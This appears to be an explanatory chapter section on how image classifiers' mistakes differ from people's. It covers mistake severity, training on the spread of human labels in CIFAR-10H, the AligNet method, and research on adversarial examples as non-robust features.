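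The severity of a mistake can be measured by how far up a hierarchy one must go to find a category that contains both the right answer and the wrong one. ImageNet's yearly competition used a hierarchical error rate in 2010 and 2011, but Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, note that most researchers have kept to plain accuracy. In 2020 Luca Bertinetto and colleagues reported that networks had become more accurate on ImageNet over several years, but the average severity of their mistakes had hardly changed.

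They also trained networks with penalties that grew with the severity of the mistake. The average mistake became milder, but accuracy usually fell. Average severity can drop simply because a network makes more mild mistakes. If a network makes 10 mistakes of severity 4 and training adds 10 of severity 1, the average drops from 4 to 2.5, although no serious mistake has gone away. In 2021 Shyamgopal Karthik and colleagues found that extra mild mistakes accounted for much of the apparent benefit of such methods.

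They got better results by leaving training alone and changing how the network chose its answer. Suppose it gives a picture probabilities of 0.40 for truck, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for dog. Confusing a cat with a dog costs 1, and confusing an animal with a vehicle costs 4. The expected cost of each answer is:

| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Truck | (0.35 + 0.25) × 4 = 2.40 |
| Cat | 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85 |
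| Dog | 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.95 |

"Truck" is the most probable single answer, but the picture probably shows an animal, so "cat" is the safer choice. The method needs no retraining, but it depends on the network's probabilities, which are least reliable for atypical pictures.

### Training on people's disagreements

A correlation between human and network errors could have many causes, so it is more informative to change what a network learns from people and see whether its errors change. Peterson and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgments about the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. Battleday and colleagues used the same judgments.

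Instead of one correct label, the target for each picture was the whole spread of human answers. If 40 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, the loss is

loss = −0.8 × ln *p*(cat) − 0.2 × ln *p*(dog)

If a network is trained on an image that 80% of people label cat and 20% label dog, its cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.50, when it gives cat a probability of 0.8 and dog 0.2. Giving cat 0.99 and dog 0.01 would raise the loss to 0.93, so training discourages the network from being more confident than people are.

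The researchers trained eight convolutional network designs on 9,000 pictures at a time, using either the spread of human labels for each picture or ordinary labels. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 pictures and on several sets less like the training data. In ImageNet-Far, the set least like the training data, the correct label for a zebra was "horse" and for a gazelle "deer".

| | Accuracy with ordinary labels | Accuracy with human labels | Loss with ordinary labels | Loss with human labels |
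|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Peterson and colleagues emphasize that human labels improved accuracy more on the distant pictures, those in ImageNet-Far. But the labels removed a smaller share of the mistakes there, about 4% compared with about 6% on CIFAR-10. The networks still misclassified nearly half of the distant pictures.

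Training networks on human labels changed their confidence more than their accuracy. They were much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right. They were also about 5% better at predicting people's second most common answer. The researchers report that these networks better resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture meant to make a network misclassify it.

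Any method that softens the labels might have similar effects. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of pictures and their labels without any information from people. The next table compares the methods on DenseNet, one of the eight designs, using a network that had already learned CIFAR-10 and was then trained further. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| Labels in the further training | Match with people's answers | Ordinary labels, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary labels, new pictures |
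|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Average human answers for the category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Human answers for each picture | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from human uncertainty in particular. Their results support this for predicting people's answers, where labels for individual pictures did best. The support is weaker for new pictures, because mixup gave most of the same improvement in DenseNet and did better than the full spread of human answers in one other design (0.43 against 0.48).

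### Teaching networks broader similarities

Human labels for ten categories reveal little about how the categories relate to one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind (2025) announced in *Nature* that November, rearranged a network's representations more directly. They noticed that networks often get similarities between closely related categories right but arrange distant categories oddly. In one image classifier, for example, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because of colour, texture or background.

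Their method, AligNet, has three stages:

1. A large network called SigLIP serves as a teacher. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of its representations to a collection of human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, including how uncertain people were.
2. They used the transformed representations to group ImageNet pictures into clusters, drew two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and let the teacher judge how similar each pair was. This produces as many artificial judgments as needed.
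3. Other networks then trained on these judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The networks had to learn from the human choices indirectly, through a teacher model. Training them directly on those choices made them worse at learning new categories from one example in almost every setting tested.

The odd-one-out choices of the 473 people were used to test networks at different levels. The table shows how often, in percent, a network chose the same picture as most people, where guessing would give 33%. ViT-B is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2 is one trained without labels. The "teacher only" rows come from a control in which the teacher had not learned from human judgments.

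| | Three broadly different categories | One category | Boundary between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-B, teacher only | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 |
| ViT-B, AligNet | 67.7 | 60.0 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| DINOv2, teacher only | 49.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 68.6 | 62.2 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |

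ViT-B was good at boundaries, which it had learned from its training labels, but barely better than guessing when the three categories were broadly different. AligNet helped most with these broadly different categories. It also made the networks' uncertainty match people's hesitation more closely, with correlations of about 0.5 for the same categories. A score above the human row means that a network predicts the majority's choice better than a single person does.

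AligNet improved the networks' accuracy as well as their agreement about similarity. Every network did better on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which are the closest test of generalization within a category. In these benchmarks, a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

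AligNet brought only small gains on altered images, averaging 1.8 points for pictures with noise, blur and similar damage and 1.4 points for sketches, sculptures and other renditions. SigLIP models got slightly worse at both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained almost nothing from AligNet on altered test sets and sometimes lost accuracy. Judgments about the similarity of small distorted patches hardly changed either. These results fit the method, since learning that a lizard belongs with other animals does not help a network recognize one in a noisy picture.

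It is less clear how much of the benefit came from people. The control with an unadjusted teacher produced most of the improvement in learning categories from a few examples. The human judgments added a small but fairly consistent amount, improving results for 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. For the odd-one-out choices in the table, human judgments clearly mattered, and the unadjusted teacher made DINOv2 worse. For BREEDS, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that even the teacher improved when it trained on its own adjusted judgments, which suggests that the human judgments helped but does not show how much.

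### Features people cannot see

Adversarial examples show the sharpest difference between human and network errors. A program can change the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network classifies it as a cat. Neither typicality nor human error rates could predict this mistake, because people find the altered photograph as easy to classify as the original.

Researchers had mostly regarded these failures as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks are responding to real regularities in the photographs. They define how useful a feature is as

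usefulness = average of (label × feature value)

where the label is +1 for one category and −1 for the other. If the feature also takes only the values +1 and −1, and both values and both categories are equally common, its usefulness is twice its cue validity minus 1. A cue validity of 0.90 gives a usefulness of 0.80.

A feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Suppose tiny changes to the pixels can reverse the feature in half of the pictures where it was right. It then agrees with the label at most 45% of the time, so its usefulness is −0.10 or lower and it is not robust. Normal training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

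People can overlook such features because each may be very weak. If 1,000 independent features each agree with the label 55% of the time, their majority vote is right about 99.9% of the time. A network can combine them all, but a person who examined only one would do little better than chance.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each picture, they chose a new label at random and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network gave that label. A picture labeled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

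In CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories, everything a person can see in these training pictures has a cue validity of about 0.10 for any label, no better than guessing. The new network still classified the ordinary test photographs well, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned must also be present in normal pictures of cats. In another version, every picture from one category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible features would call ordinary dogs cats, but the trained networks still did far better than chance on the test photographs.

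The opposite experiment removed the invisible features. It used a network trained to resist adversarial changes to generate new pictures that preserved only the features this network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly resistant network. Training on control pictures, which preserved the features of an ordinary network, gave good accuracy but almost no resistance. Different network designs gave the same results, so the pictures were not just carrying a hidden copy of the first network's weights.

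This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not use predictive features. A new network trained on these examples cannot learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that a network has found a useful feature that people miss.

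*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the invisible features are mixed up with features that people do use. For example, a network might respond to a small but highly predictive part of a cat, such as its whiskers, and an attacker could alter that response without changing the cat's overall appearance. On this view, people may use whiskers too, but a tiny change to them affects only the network.

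*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features that adversarial examples exploit are outside the task that produced them. These features worked well for training classifiers on labels but poorly for methods that learn without labels. If they were as informative as ordinary visual features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. They therefore resemble shortcuts, although they still work on ordinary test photographs.

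Training against adversarial changes makes a network rely less on such features, but it does not make the network's errors human-like. In figures that Muttenthaler and colleagues quote for one vision transformer, this training raised accuracy on sketches and other renditions from 32.8% to 50.7%, but lowered it on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.7% to 73.4%. Accuracy also fell from 11.3% to 8.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that people find easier than networks do.
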